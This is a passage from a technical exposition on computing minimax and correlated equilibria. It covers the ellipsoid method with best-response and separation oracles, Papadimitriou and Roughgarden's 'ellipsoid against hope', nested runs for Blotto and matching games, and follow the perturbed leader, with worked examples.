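A game with two boxes illustrates this. Box 1 costs 1 to open, box 2 costs 2, and the hider uses box 1 with probability p. The payoff is 1 − 2p/3 if the searcher opens box 1 first and (2 + p)/3 if she opens box 2 first. These are equal at p = 1/3, so the value of the game is 7/9 ≈ 0.778. Every point (p, U) with both coordinates between 0 and 1 lies in the circle of radius 0.71 around (0.5, 0.5), so the ellipsoid method can start with that circle.

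| Step | Area of ellipse | p at centre | U at centre | Best reply opens first | Payoff | Half to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.500 | 0.500 | box 1 | 0.667 | U ≥ 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.500 | 0.736 | box 1 | 0.667 | U + 2p/3 ≤ 1.069 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.294 | 0.633 | box 2 | 0.765 | U ≥ 0.633 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.172 | 0.786 | box 2 | 0.724 | U − p/3 ≤ 0.729 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.374 | 0.700 | box 1 | 0.751 | U ≥ 0.700 |

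In steps 2 and 4 the centre's U is higher than the payoff, so the reply gives the cut. In the other steps the centre is feasible. The payoff column shows what each p guarantees, so the method should keep the best p found so far. After three steps the best is p = 0.294, which guarantees 0.765 and is a 0.013-minimax strategy.

### Counting the steps

A point is good if it is feasible and its U is at least v − ε, where v is the value of the game. Until the method reaches a good centre, no cut removes a good point, because a cut from a violated inequality keeps all feasible points, and a cut from a feasible centre with U below v − ε keeps every point with a higher U. So if the good points include a ball of radius r, the ellipsoid contains that ball until the method reaches a good centre.

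The volume of a ball in n dimensions is proportional to the n-th power of its radius. After k steps the ellipsoid has at most exp(−k/(2(n + 1))) times the volume of the starting ball, so a method that has met no good centre satisfies

rⁿ ≤ exp(−k/(2(n + 1))) × Rⁿ, and hence k ≤ 2n(n + 1) ln(R/r).

After more steps than this, at least one centre was good.

We still need to find r. We take an optimal strategy and move ε/4 of its probability to uniform play. Every probability is then at least ε/(4n), and the guarantee has dropped by at most ε/4. We set U to v − ε/2 and shift this point in any direction by at most r = ε/(4n^1.5). The probability that the program left out changes by at most √n × r = ε/(4n), so no probability becomes negative. The payoff against any reply also changes by at most ε/(4n), which is less than the gap of at least ε/4 between U and the guarantee when n is at least 2.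 All the shifted points are therefore good, and they form the required ball.

With R = √2 the bound becomes 2n(n + 1) ln(4√2 n^1.5/ε). The allowed error ε appears only inside the logarithm, because r is proportional to ε and the number of steps depends on ln(1/r). For ten boxes the bound is about 2,150 steps at ε = 0.01 and 4,180 steps at ε = 0.000001. Each further decimal digit of accuracy adds about 507 steps to the bound.

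### Recovering player 2's strategy

The run produces a strategy for player 1. Player 2's strategy is a distribution over 3.6 million orders, which the method never lists in full. However, the oracle returns some of these orders as replies during the run. We store the replies that produced cuts and call this set J. The small game in which player 2 may use only the replies in J has n rows and at most as many columns as there were steps, so we can solve it with an ordinary linear program.

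Player 2's optimal strategy in the small game is ε-minimax in the full game. Let v_J be the value of the small game, which is at least v because player 2 has fewer options. The ellipsoid method, run on the small game from the same starting ball, can go through the same centres. This is because every cut in the original run came from a reply in J, a sign condition or a feasible centre, and all of these cuts are also valid in the small game. The step bound holds for the small game too, so the run must have reached a feasible centre with U ≥ v_J − ε. That centre is also feasible in the full game, where every feasible point has U ≤ v, so v_J ≤ v + ε.

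Player 1 has the same n strategies in both games, so a strategy for player 2 that limits player 1's payoff to at most v_J in the small game does the same in the full game, and v_J is at most v + ε.

In the two-box run, both orders are in J after step 4, so the small game is the whole game. In its solution, the searcher opens box 1 first with probability 1/3. With ten boxes and ε = 0.01, J contains at most about 2,150 orders, and some optimal strategy of the small game uses at most ten of them.

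The small game also lets the solver stop early. The value of the full game lies between the best guarantee found so far and v_J, so the solver can compute v_J every few hundred steps and stop once the two numbers are within ε of each other.

### Exact solutions

If all payoffs are fractions, the method can find the exact value. Suppose we measure payoffs in units that make the box costs whole numbers adding up to 100. An optimal vertex of player 1's program solves n + 1 linear equations whose coefficients are whole numbers of size at most B = 100. By Cramer's rule, its U, which equals v, is a fraction whose denominator is a determinant, and Hadamard's inequality bounds that determinant by D = (B√(n + 1))ⁿ⁺¹. For ten boxes, D is about 5 × 10²⁷. The value v_J of the small game is also a fraction with denominator at most D. Two different fractions with denominators up to D differ by at least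 1/D², so if v_J and v are closer than that, they are equal.

With payoffs between 0 and 1, this requires an error of about 10⁻⁵⁸, for which the step bound is about 30,500. Solving the small game with exact arithmetic then gives the value of the full game and an optimal strategy for player 2.

Player 1's exact strategy takes more work. His optimal strategies are the points p that earn at least v against every reply, and often there is only one such point. A single point has no volume, so the ellipsoid method can't find it by shrinking volume. The method can't rule the point out this way either, because a set inside an ellipsoid of tiny volume must be small but may still contain points, as *Vanishing Ideals and the Computational Tractability of Sum-of-Squares over Boolean Domains* (2026) notes.

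*On finding exact solutions of linear programs in the oracle model* (Dadush, Végh and Zambelli, 2026) describes how earlier authors dealt with this. Khachiyan loosened the inequalities by a tiny amount, chosen so that the loosened set has volume if the original set contains a point and is empty otherwise. Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver let the ellipsoid flatten. They then used a rounding technique, simultaneous Diophantine approximation, to find a lower-dimensional subspace that contains the whole set, and restarted the method inside it. Each restart lowers the dimension, so there are at most n restarts.

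Dadush and colleagues avoid rounding. Their algorithm finds exact optimal solutions to the program and its dual with on the order of n² log(n/δ) oracle calls, where δ measures how close the constraint vectors come to being linearly dependent. The user does not have to know δ. The oracle must always return one of the original constraints. A best-response oracle does this, because each of its cuts is the payoff constraint of one pure strategy.

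### Ellipsoid against hope

The recovery step needs only the cuts, and even a run that finds no feasible point produces a list of replies. When the value of the game is known in advance, such a run is enough to find player 2's strategy. Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden used this idea in an algorithm they called "ellipsoid against hope" because it runs the method on a program known to have no solution.

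They wanted to compute correlated equilibria. In a game with many players, a mediator draws one action for each player from a joint distribution and privately recommends it to her. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by playing a different action from the one recommended. With 20 players and two actions each, the distribution must assign a probability to each of 1,048,576 combinations of actions, but there are only 40 ways to deviate, such as "player 7 plays B when told A".

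Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler had turned this into a zero-sum game in 1989. Player 1 picks a deviation, or none, and earns what the deviating player gains from it. Player 2, the mediator, picks a combination of actions. A correlated equilibrium is a mixed strategy for player 2 that holds player 1's expected payoff to 0, so one exists if the value of the game is 0.

Hart and Schmeidler proved this by finding a reply to every mixed strategy of player 1. Suppose player 1 makes some other player switch from A to B with weight 0.3 and from B to A with weight 0.6. If that player chooses A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, the switches in each direction have total weight 0.2, so they leave her probabilities unchanged. When every player independently draws an action from probabilities that the switches leave unchanged, player 1 earns exactly 0 on average.

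The program "find a mixed strategy for player 1 that earns at least ε against every combination" therefore has no solution, but the algorithm runs the ellipsoid method on it anyway. At each centre p, it computes and stores a reply that holds p to 0 or less, then keeps the half of the ellipsoid whose strategies earn more than p against that reply. If some strategy earned at least ε against all the stored replies, a small ball of strategies around it would earn a positive amount against all of them, so every cut would have kept the whole ball. Once the ellipsoid has less volume than the ball, no strategy can earn ε or more against all the stored replies.

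So for every strategy of player 1, some stored reply keeps his payoff below ε. By the minimax theorem, one mixture of stored replies then keeps his payoff below ε whatever he plays, and solving the small game finds that mixture. Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang (2026) finish the argument this way in *Ellipsoid Against Hope*, a chapter of a tutorial for the 2026 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation. Farina (2024), in *Computation of exact equilibria*, describes the algorithm as a constructive proof of the minimax theorem.

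The original version had a numerical flaw. Its replies were independent random draws for all players, so each cut averaged many constraints and took more digits to write down than any single constraint. The starting radius and stopping volume were right for the original constraints but not for the averaged ones. Noah Stein, Pablo Parrilo and Asuman Ozdaglar found a symmetric three-player game with two actions per player on which the algorithm fails to return an exact equilibrium.

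Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2018), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, repaired this by turning the random reply into a single combination of actions. The average payoff under the random reply is 0, so the first player has an action that keeps the average at 0 or less when she plays it for certain. The method fixes that action and then does the same for each remaining player in turn, which takes at most 40 evaluations of the average in the game with 20 players. Each cut is then one of the original constraints, and the final equilibrium mixes at most 41 of the million combinations.

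At the end of the run, the program formed by the stored replies might still have solutions, but only in a flat set, which has no volume. Jiang and Leyton-Brown therefore tighten its payoff constraints slightly. If a point satisfied the tightened constraints, a small cube of points next to it would satisfy the original ones, and a cube has volume. So the tightened program has no solution, and by duality the stored replies contain an exact equilibrium.

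Their bound on the number of steps is 5N(5N⁴ + 7N⁵) ln u, where N is the sum of the squares of the players' numbers of actions and u is the largest payoff. For 20 players with two actions each and payoffs up to 10, N is 80 and the bound is about 21 trillion. Listing the million or so combinations of actions and solving one linear program would be much faster for a game of this size, but the number of combinations doubles with each new player, while the bound grows only polynomially. Jiang and Leyton-Brown note that better estimates of the starting ball and the stopping volume would lower the bound.

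### Replies that are only good enough

Ellipsoid against hope doesn't need a best response, because any response that holds the centre to at most the value of the game gives a valid cut. Farina and Pipis, in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games*, call such a response a good-enough response. The user has to know the value in advance, but a good-enough response may be easy to compute when a best response is not.

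Games that unfold over several moves are an example. Farina and Pipis show that finding the mediator's best reply can be NP-hard there, so researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it. A good-enough reply only has to leave each player's strategy unchanged by the deviation, as in the example with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. When the deviations are linear, a linear program finds such a strategy. A player may have exponentially many pure strategies, so trying them all to get a single reply would take too long. Farina and Pipis instead write the unchanged strategy as a mixture of at most d + 1 pure strategies, where d is the dimension of the player's strategy polytope, and try only those.

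The method makes at most O(N⁷φ) oracle calls, where N is the dimension of the small player's strategy set and φ is the number of bits needed to write one inequality. The ellipsoid must shrink to a volume of 2^(−O(N⁵φ)), and shrinking it by a factor of e takes on the order of N steps, so a single run takes O(N⁶φ) steps. Because the set may be flat, the method uses up to N runs, following Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver. The exact solution is a mixture of at most N replies.

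Daskalakis, Farina and Zhang (2026) used the same algorithm to solve part of an old problem about fixed points in *Polynomial-time computation of ℓ_p-contraction fixed points for even p*. A contraction is a function f that brings any two points closer together, and it has exactly one point x* with f(x*) = x*. Applying f repeatedly leads to x*, but very slowly if f shrinks distances by only a tiny fraction γ. Their algorithm works for distances of the form (Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where p is an even whole number, and its running time is polynomial in p, the dimension d and log(1/ε). Previously, such an algorithm was known only for p = 2.

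They set up a game in which player 2 picks a point x and player 1 picks a function G from a restricted class of polynomials. The payoff is G(x)·(x − f(x)). Player 2 can keep the payoff at 0 by playing x*, so the value of the game is known. Player 2 has infinitely many strategies, but the ellipsoid method still applies because about dp coefficients describe player 1's choice.

The run returns a mixture of points against which every G has payoff at most ε. One of the permitted functions G is the gradient of Q, where Q(x) is the p-th power of the distance from x to x*. For this G, the payoff at x is at least Q(x) − Q(f(x)) because Q is convex, and that is at least γQ(x) because f is a contraction. The average of Q over the mixture is therefore at most ε/γ, so at least one of the points has Q(x) ≤ ε/γ. The algorithm can set ε small enough to make up for a small γ because its running time depends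 only logarithmically on ε.

The permitted functions must also be monotone. Monotonicity is a condition on every pair of points, so checking it directly for a candidate G would be difficult. Daskalakis and colleagues use a routine that takes any G and returns either a good-enough reply to it or two points that prove G is not monotone, and either result gives a cut.

### Arithmetic and speed

The update formula contains a square root, so a computer has to round. A rounded ellipsoid may miss part of the set, and the standard remedy is to enlarge it slightly after every step. The volume then shrinks less per step. Jiang and Leyton-Brown use a factor of exp(−1/(5n)), which with ten variables removes only 2% of the volume per step and more than doubles the bound on the number of steps.

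Numerical precision is a greater difficulty. The matrix P contains the squares of the ellipsoid's axis lengths. Once the longest axis is 10⁸ times the shortest, these squares differ by a factor of 10¹⁶, and double-precision numbers, which hold about 16 digits, can no longer represent both in one matrix. An exact solution with an error of 10⁻⁵⁸ needs software arithmetic with many more digits, which makes each operation much slower.

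The number of steps grows with n² even when ε is moderate. With 1,000 strategies for player 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 33 million steps. Each step calls the oracle once and updates a matrix with a million entries, for a total of more than 3 × 10¹³ entry updates. Easy games take nearly as many steps as hard ones, because a cut through the centre shrinks the volume by the same factor in every game. Only the early stop, or cuts that pass beyond the centre and remove more than half of the ellipsoid, can shorten a run. Dadush and colleagues report that other cutting-plane methods need a number of oracle calls proportional to n instead of n².

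These computational demands explain why few people run the algorithm. Daskalakis and colleagues' methods nest one run of ellipsoid against hope inside another, and they call making these methods efficient in practice a pressing question.

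## The ellipsoid method when both players have exponentially many strategies

In the box game, player 1's linear program had eleven variables, so a computer could store the centre of an ellipsoid. For Blotto with 100 troops and 10 battlefields, the program has 4.3 trillion variables and as many constraints. A best-response oracle can still handle the constraints, but storing a single centre takes 4.3 trillion numbers, and the matrix P has about 1.8 × 10²⁵ entries.

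Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008) listed this obstacle among the open problems in their paper on ellipsoid against hope. They asked about correlated equilibria in games where each player has exponentially many strategies, such as choosing a path through a network, and noted that "no standard techniques" work on linear programs with exponentially many variables and constraints. Gupta, Goemans and Jaillet (2016), in *Solving Combinatorial Games using Products, Projections and Lexicographically Optimal Bases*, point out that the remark also applies to von Neumann's linear program for zero-sum games.

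Ahmadinejad and colleagues get round the obstacle by changing the program. In a game with a bilinear form, the payoff depends only on the two players' average vectors. Player 1 can therefore choose a point x of his strategy polytope instead of a probability for each pure strategy:

maximise U
subject to x in player 1's strategy polytope,
xᵀMy ≥ U for every pure strategy y of player 2.

For the Blotto game this program has 1,011 variables (the marginals and U). It still has exponentially many constraints, but the ellipsoid method needs only a separation oracle. The oracle runs two tests on each centre (x, U). The payoff test checks whether x earns at least U against every reply, and the membership test checks whether some mixed strategy has marginals x.

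The payoff test still compares U with x's payoff against player 2's best reply, which takes one run of the dynamic program in Blotto. The membership test is harder than it was when player 1 had few strategies. Then it only had to check that his probabilities were non-negative and added up to 1, but now the conditions that define the strategy polytope may be unknown or too numerous to list.

### Optimising and separating are equally hard

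Player 1's best-response routine maximises linear functions over his polytope, but the membership test needs a routine that separates points from the polytope. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver (1981), in *The Ellipsoid Method and Its Consequences in Combinatorial Optimization*, proved that for any family of convex sets, one of these problems can be solved in polynomial time if and only if the other can.

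Whether separating a point or maximising a linear function looks easier depends on how the set is described. If we have a list of inequalities, we can separate a point by checking each one, but maximising requires solving a linear program. If we have a list of corners, we can maximise by trying each one, but separating a point requires solving a linear program. A best-response routine lets us maximise as in the second case, even though there are too many corners to list.

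The ellipsoid method itself turns a separation routine into an optimisation routine. For the membership test we need the converse. Suppose we want to test a point x*. For any vector of weights w, every point x of the polytope satisfies

w·x ≤ maxᵥ w·v,

where v runs over the pure strategies, because x is an average of pure strategies. If w·x* is larger than the right-hand side, this inequality separates x* from the polytope. So we restrict each weight to lie between −1 and 1 and look for the w with the largest margin, w·x* − maxᵥ w·v.

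This search is itself a zero-sum game in which one player chooses w, the other chooses a pure strategy v, and the payoff is w·(x* − v). Since w has few coordinates and there are exponentially many choices of v, the method for games with one small player applies. At each centre w, the best-response routine for player 1 in the original game finds the v with the largest w·v. If w·x* > w·v, the search has found a separating inequality and stops. Otherwise v gives a cut, and the search continues with a smaller ellipsoid.

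By the minimax theorem, the value of this game is the smallest total of |x*ᵢ − xᵢ| over all points x of the polytope, because the best reply to x sets each weight to 1 or −1 to match the sign of x*ᵢ − xᵢ. The value is zero exactly when x* lies in the polytope. A search with error ε can therefore wrongly accept only points within a total distance ε of the polytope. In Blotto, if the payoffs on each battlefield lie between 0 and 1, replacing such a point with the nearest point of the polytope changes the payoff against any reply by at most ε.

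Grötschel and colleagues also remove this error for polytopes whose corners have coordinates that are fractions of bounded size, which covers Blotto, rankings and matchings. They change the weights by tiny amounts so that only one corner is optimal, compute a point very close to that corner, and round each coordinate to the nearest fraction with a small enough denominator.

The equivalence holds only if the set contains a ball of known radius, or if we at least know the flat space in which it lies and a ball within that space. Grötschel and colleagues show that an algorithm needs this condition if it knows nothing else about the set. Suppose a convex set in the plane is a thin needle that starts at the origin and points somewhere between the two axes, and we want to maximise the sum of the coordinates. However many points an algorithm tests, some needle is thin enough to miss all of them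 except the origin. The tests would give the same results for a needle half as long, so the algorithm can't tell the two apart, even though their best values differ by at least ½.

Blotto's strategy polytope has zero volume in the space of its 1,010 marginals, because the marginals satisfy 11 known equations. The probabilities on each of the 10 battlefields add up to 1, and the expected number of troops adds up to 100. Using these equations to eliminate 11 marginals leaves 999, and in those coordinates the polytope has volume. Adding the variable U brings the ellipsoid method to 1,000 dimensions. The search over weights doesn't need this elimination, because the weights fill a box.

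### A small Blotto game

Take three troops a side and three battlefields worth one point each, with ties worth half a point. The game is symmetric, so its value is 1.5. Here are three centres that the method could meet, each with the same marginals on every battlefield:

| Troops sent to each battlefield | U at centre | Payoff guaranteed by x | In the polytope? | What the method keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
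| 0 with probability 2/3, 3 with probability 1/3 | 1.2 | 1 | not tested | points that earn at least U against (1, 1, 1) |
| 0 or 2, with probability 1/2 each | 1.4 | 1.5 | no | points with x(1, 2) + x(2, 2) + x(3, 2) ≤ 1 |
| 0, 1 or 2, with probability 1/3 each | 1.4 | 1.5 | yes | points with U ≥ 1.4 |

The payoff test comes first because it needs only one run of the dynamic program. The centre in the top row fails this test, so the method can cut without testing membership.

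The centre in the middle row passes the payoff test. Its marginals add up correctly and appear to guarantee 1.5, the full value of the game. But no mix of divisions produces them, because each division would have to consist of three amounts that are 0 or 2, and these can't add up to 3. The membership test detects this by searching for weights that give the centre a higher score than every division. Suppose it first puts weight 1 on sending two troops to battlefield 1 and weight 0 on everything else. The centre scores 1/2, but the dynamic program finds the division (2, 1, 0), which scores 1, so these weights fail and the division gives a cut for the search. Suppose it later puts weight 1 on sending two troops to each of the three battlefields. The centre now scores 3/2, while the best division scores only 1, since sending two troops to two battlefields would take four. The inequality in the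 table therefore separates the centre from the polytope, and the outer run uses it as its next cut.

No weights work for the centre in the bottom row, so the search has to continue until its ellipsoid is too small to contain any good weights. Points inside the polytope therefore take the most computation to test.

### Recovering a mixed strategy

The outer run ends with a point x, and the player needs a mixed strategy with marginals x. The membership test on x has already collected the necessary pure strategies, which are the stored replies in the game over weights. Each time a set of weights failed, the best-response routine returned a division that proved the failure. A linear program restricted to these divisions finds a mixture whose marginals are within ε of x. In the small game, it could return (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2) with probability 1/3 each.

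Ahmadinejad and colleagues obtain the exact version from linear programming duality. Finding a probability distribution over pure strategies with marginals x is a linear program with exponentially many variables and few constraints. Its dual therefore has few variables and exponentially many constraints, so the ellipsoid method can solve it. The oracle returns constraints for only polynomially many pure strategies during the run, and the original program still has a solution when restricted to those strategies.

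An older construction by Grötschel and colleagues limits how many pure strategies the mixture needs. It starts from any pure strategy and follows the straight line through x until the line leaves the polytope. In the example, the line from (2, 1, 0) leaves at the midpoint of (1, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 1), so x is one third of (2, 1, 0) plus two thirds of that midpoint. The exit point lies on a lower-dimensional face of the polytope. The construction repeats inside that face, starting from (1, 0, 2), and the line through the exit point ends at (0, 2, 1).

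Each step lowers the dimension by at least one, so any point in a polytope of dimension d is a mixture of at most d + 1 pure strategies. For 100 troops and 10 battlefields, player 1 has an exactly optimal strategy that uses at most 1,000 of his 4.3 trillion divisions. Lipton and Young's bound is larger than this even for an error of 0.1.

### What the nesting costs

The algorithm has three levels. An outer ellipsoid run searches over points (x, U). When a centre passes the payoff test, an inner ellipsoid run searches over weights. Each step of the inner run calls the best-response routine. Recovering the mixed strategy requires another inner run at the end but adds no further level.

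The step counts of the outer and inner runs multiply. With 1,000 variables and ε = 0.01, the bound for a game with one small player was about 33 million steps. If both runs take that many, and every centre needs a full membership test, the total is about 10¹⁵ inner steps. Each inner step runs a dynamic program with 51,510 additions and updates a matrix with a million entries. At a billion entries per second, the matrix updates alone would take about 35,000 years. The bound that Behnezhad and colleagues give for the algorithm is 10²⁸ operations for this game. They attribute the slowness to the nesting, since the separation oracle must itself solve a linear program with exponentially many constraints.

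Real runs would be shorter, because many centres fail the payoff test and a search over weights stops as soon as it finds a separating inequality, but they would still be far slower than solving the compact linear program for Blotto. Grötschel and colleagues wanted to prove that a large number of problems can be solved in polynomial time and to show where practical algorithms might be found, not to compete with specialised algorithms. De Oliveira Filho (2014) likewise explains in the lecture notes *The Ellipsoid Method* that interior-point methods replaced the ellipsoid method for solving linear programs, but that it remains a theoretical tool because of the equivalence theorem.

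Nesting the runs only slightly worsens the dependence on accuracy. Each run contributes a factor of log(1/ε), so the number of best-response calls grows with the square of log(1/ε). With 1,000 variables in each run, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.000001 roughly triples the bound on calls.

Nested runs of the ellipsoid method also appear in the setting that Papadimitriou and Roughgarden originally asked about. Anagnostides and colleagues consider games with several players whose payoffs are linear in each player's vector. Their algorithm uses an outer run of ellipsoid against hope to compute a correlated equilibrium for a restricted class of deviations. At every step, an inner run for each player computes the good-enough reply. The running time is polynomial in log(1/ε).

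### The matching duel

Blotto can be solved without the ellipsoid method because it has a compact linear program. The matching duel, in which two websites each pair up the same users, is different. With 100 users, there are 4,950 coordinates, one for each possible pair, but about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ ways to pair everyone up.

Ahmadinejad and colleagues need only a way to find a best response. Given player 1's marginals, player 2 computes for each pair {u, v} the chance that user u prefers her site if she pairs u with v, and the same for v. She multiplies each chance by the probability that the random user is that person, and the sum is the pair's weight. Her best response is the perfect matching with the largest total weight, which an algorithm Jack Edmonds published in 1965 finds in polynomial time. Since the payoff is bilinear, the nested ellipsoid method then solves the duel in polynomial time.

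The compact program of Immorlica and colleagues cannot be used here, because Rothvoss (2013) proved that describing the perfect matchings among n users takes at least 2^(cn) inequalities, for some constant c > 0.

A polytope with exponentially many inequalities can still have a fast separation routine, and then the inner ellipsoid run is unnecessary. In Edmonds's inequalities for perfect matchings, the probabilities of the pairs are non-negative, the probabilities of the pairs that include any one user add up to 1, and for every group with an odd number of users, the probabilities of the pairs that link the group to the outside add up to at least 1. The last condition holds because at least one member of an odd group must be paired with someone outside it.

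The condition on odd groups is necessary. Suppose six users are split into two groups of three, with probability 1/2 on each pair within a group and 0 on each pair across the groups. Each user's probabilities add up to 1, but the pairs leaving either group have total probability 0. No mixture of perfect matchings has these marginals, because every perfect matching pairs at least one member of each group with someone in the other.

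With 100 users there are 2⁹⁸ such conditions, or about 3 × 10²⁹. Manfred Padberg and M. R. Rao showed in 1979 how to find the one with the smallest total by adapting an algorithm for minimum cuts in networks. If that total is at least 1, all the conditions hold. Otherwise, the group with that total gives a separating inequality. A solver that uses this routine for the membership test runs the ellipsoid method only once, but that run still takes hundreds of millions of steps for 100 users at ε = 0.01.

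### Spanning trees and patrols

Ahmadinejad and colleagues state their result for any zero-sum game that has a bilinear form with polynomially many coordinates and a polynomial-time best-response routine for each player. This often makes it simpler to show that a game can be solved. For the duel between search trees, Immorlica and colleagues had to construct a flow with extra variables. The general result needs only a dynamic program for the best tree. If D(a, b, k) is the largest total weight of a tree on items a to b whose first query is the player's k-th, and w(c, k) is the weight of querying item c at that point, then

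D(a, b, k) = max over c from a to b of [w(c, k) + D(a, c − 1, k + 1) + D(c + 1, b, k + 1)],

where an empty stretch of items counts as 0.

Gupta and colleagues rewrite von Neumann's program over the two strategy polytopes in the same way. They also bound the number of digits in the coordinates of the corners of the new program's feasible set, which shows that the ellipsoid method can find an exact equilibrium in polynomial time. In one of their examples, each player picks a spanning tree of a network, which is a set of links that connects all the nodes without forming a loop. Player 1 wants to minimize the number of links the two trees share, and player 2 wants to maximize it.

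With ten nodes and a link between every two of them, there are 10⁸ spanning trees but only 45 links, so each player's point has 45 coordinates. To find a best response, a player sorts the links by weight and adds each one in turn unless it closes a loop. Because this network is symmetric, a player who picks a spanning tree uniformly at random includes each link with probability 9/45 = 1/5. Any opposing tree has nine links, so the two trees share 1.8 links on average. Both players can enforce this average, so it is the value of the game. In less regular networks, the players' optimal marginals can differ, and finding the value takes computation.

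Spanning trees have a compact description, so an ordinary linear program also solves this game. Gupta and colleagues treat the ellipsoid solution as the starting point and spend most of the paper on faster iterative methods.

Another use is in security games, where a defender assigns patrols to targets and an attacker decides what to attack. There are about 17 trillion ways to assign ten patrols to 100 targets, but if the payoff on each target depends only on the chance that a patrol is there, 100 coverage probabilities describe the defender's strategy. If the attacker picks a single target, he has only 100 pure strategies, and the method for one small player works. If he also chooses among exponentially many plans, such as routes through a road network, the nested method applies. According to Ahmadinejad and colleagues, Haifeng Xu and colleagues, working independently at about the same time,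 implicitly used a similar idea for a class of security games in 2014.

The approach requires payoffs that are linear in the marginals, which *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) calls a very restrictive assumption. The paper extends the use of marginals to payoffs with diminishing returns, such as when an attacker gains less from each additional target, but it uses entirely different techniques instead of the ellipsoid method.

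## Follow the perturbed leader

The nested ellipsoid method needs a matrix with a million entries to solve a game with 1,000 variables, while follow the perturbed leader needs only one vector per player. The latter simulates two players playing the game many times. In each round, each player chooses the best reply to all of the other's past moves, with some random noise added. Each player's average move is a near-optimal strategy.

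### From regret to minimax strategies

A player's regret after T rounds is how much more he would have earned with the best single strategy in hindsight. Suppose player 1 plays rock three times against paper, scissors and paper. He earns 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. Scissors every time would have earned 1 + ½ + 1 = 2.5, so his regret is 1.5. If xₜ and yₜ are the players' vectors in round t, the two regrets are

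player 1: maxₓ Σₜ xᵀMyₜ − Σₜ xₜᵀMyₜ
player 2: Σₜ xₜᵀMyₜ − min_y Σₜ xₜᵀMy.

If neither player's regret over T rounds exceeds r, the players' average strategies x̄ and ȳ are 2r/T-minimax. Let a be the average payoff per round to player 1 and v the value of the game. Player 2's regret is at most r, so no reply to x̄ brings player 1's payoff below a − r/T. Player 1's regret is also at most r, so no reply to ȳ earns player 1 more than a + r/T. Player 1's best reply to any strategy of player 2 earns at least v, so a is at least v − r/T, and x̄ therefore guarantees player 1 at least v − 2r/T. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that ȳ holds player 1 to at most v + 2r/T.

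Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced this way of solving games in 1996, and Immorlica and colleagues use it for duels. It reduces solving a game to finding a rule of play whose regret r grows more slowly than T. If r grows like √T, the error 2r/T shrinks like 1/√T.

The most player 1 can earn against ȳ, minus what x̄ guarantees, equals the sum of the two players' regrets divided by T. A solver can compute this gap with the oracles while it runs and stop once it is small enough.

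### Why replying to the past is not enough

The obvious rule is to play the best response to the opponent's past moves. It is called follow the leader because the player picks the strategy that would have earned the most so far.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 earns 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability 3/4 in the first round and then alternates between tails and heads. This is a version of an example by Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*. From the second round on, player 1's expected payoffs are as follows:

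| Round | Total so far for heads | Total so far for tails | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | heads | tails | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.25 | tails | heads | 0 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.25 | heads | tails | 0 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 2.25 | tails | heads | 0 |

The leader changes every round, always too late for player 1 to benefit. After 100 rounds he has earned nothing, while playing heads every time would have earned 50. His regret grows in proportion to T, so the link between regret and minimax strategies gives no useful bound. Every deterministic rule has this problem, because an opponent who knows the rule can predict each move.

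When both players follow the leader, neither is trying to exploit the other, and their average strategies converge to optimal ones. George Brown proposed this procedure, called fictitious play, in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved the same year that it converges. Her analysis gives an error bound of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) after t rounds, where m and n are the numbers of pure strategies. In Blotto with 4.3 trillion ways for each side to divide its troops, the exponent is so close to zero that the bound is useless.

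Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error is of order t^(−1/2). Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted this in 2014 for the case where an adversary breaks ties. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a 10-by-10 game in which the error shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3), even though no ties occur after the first step.

Fictitious play can be much slower. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs, for every whole number k ≥ 2, a game in which the error after t rounds shrinks like t^(−1/k). For k = 10, each player has 116 strategies, and reducing the error to a tenth of its size takes ten billion times as many rounds.

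### The algorithm

James Hannan showed in 1957 that adding random noise solves the problem of the changing leader. Kalai and Vempala simplified his proof and extended the method to problems where each decision is a vector, such as a path through a network, so it can handle exponentially many decisions.

When player 2 plays yₜ, the vector sₜ = Myₜ holds what each coordinate of player 1's strategy earns. In Blotto, it has one entry for each number of troops on each battlefield. Before the first round, player 1 chooses a noise level L and sets a total G to zero. In every round he then does the following:

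1. He draws a noise vector p whose coordinates are independent and uniform between 0 and L. In other words, p is a random point in a cube of side L.
2. He calls his best-response oracle on G + p, and it returns the pure strategy x with the largest x·(G + p).
3. He plays x.
4. He observes player 2's move yₜ and adds sₜ to G.

Player 2 does the same with her own total, noise and oracle, except that she looks for the smallest payoff. After T rounds, the solver returns a list of each player's moves, where each entry has probability 1/T.

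In the matching-pennies example, suppose player 1 uses L = 7.07. One side always leads by ½, but the noise often reverses this lead, so he plays the leading side with probability 0.568 instead of 1. He wins each round with probability 0.432 and earns about 43 over 100 rounds, which reduces his regret from 50 to about 7.

### Why the regret is small

The proof compares the real player with an imaginary one who already knows the opponent's current move and includes it in his total before he calls the oracle. Kalai and Vempala call this "be the leader". The imaginary player has very little regret, and the noise makes the real player behave almost like him.

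Three numbers measure the size of the problem:

- D is the largest distance between two of the player's strategies, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences of their coordinates.
- R is the width of the range of payoffs in one round.
- A is the largest possible sum of the absolute values of the entries of sₜ.

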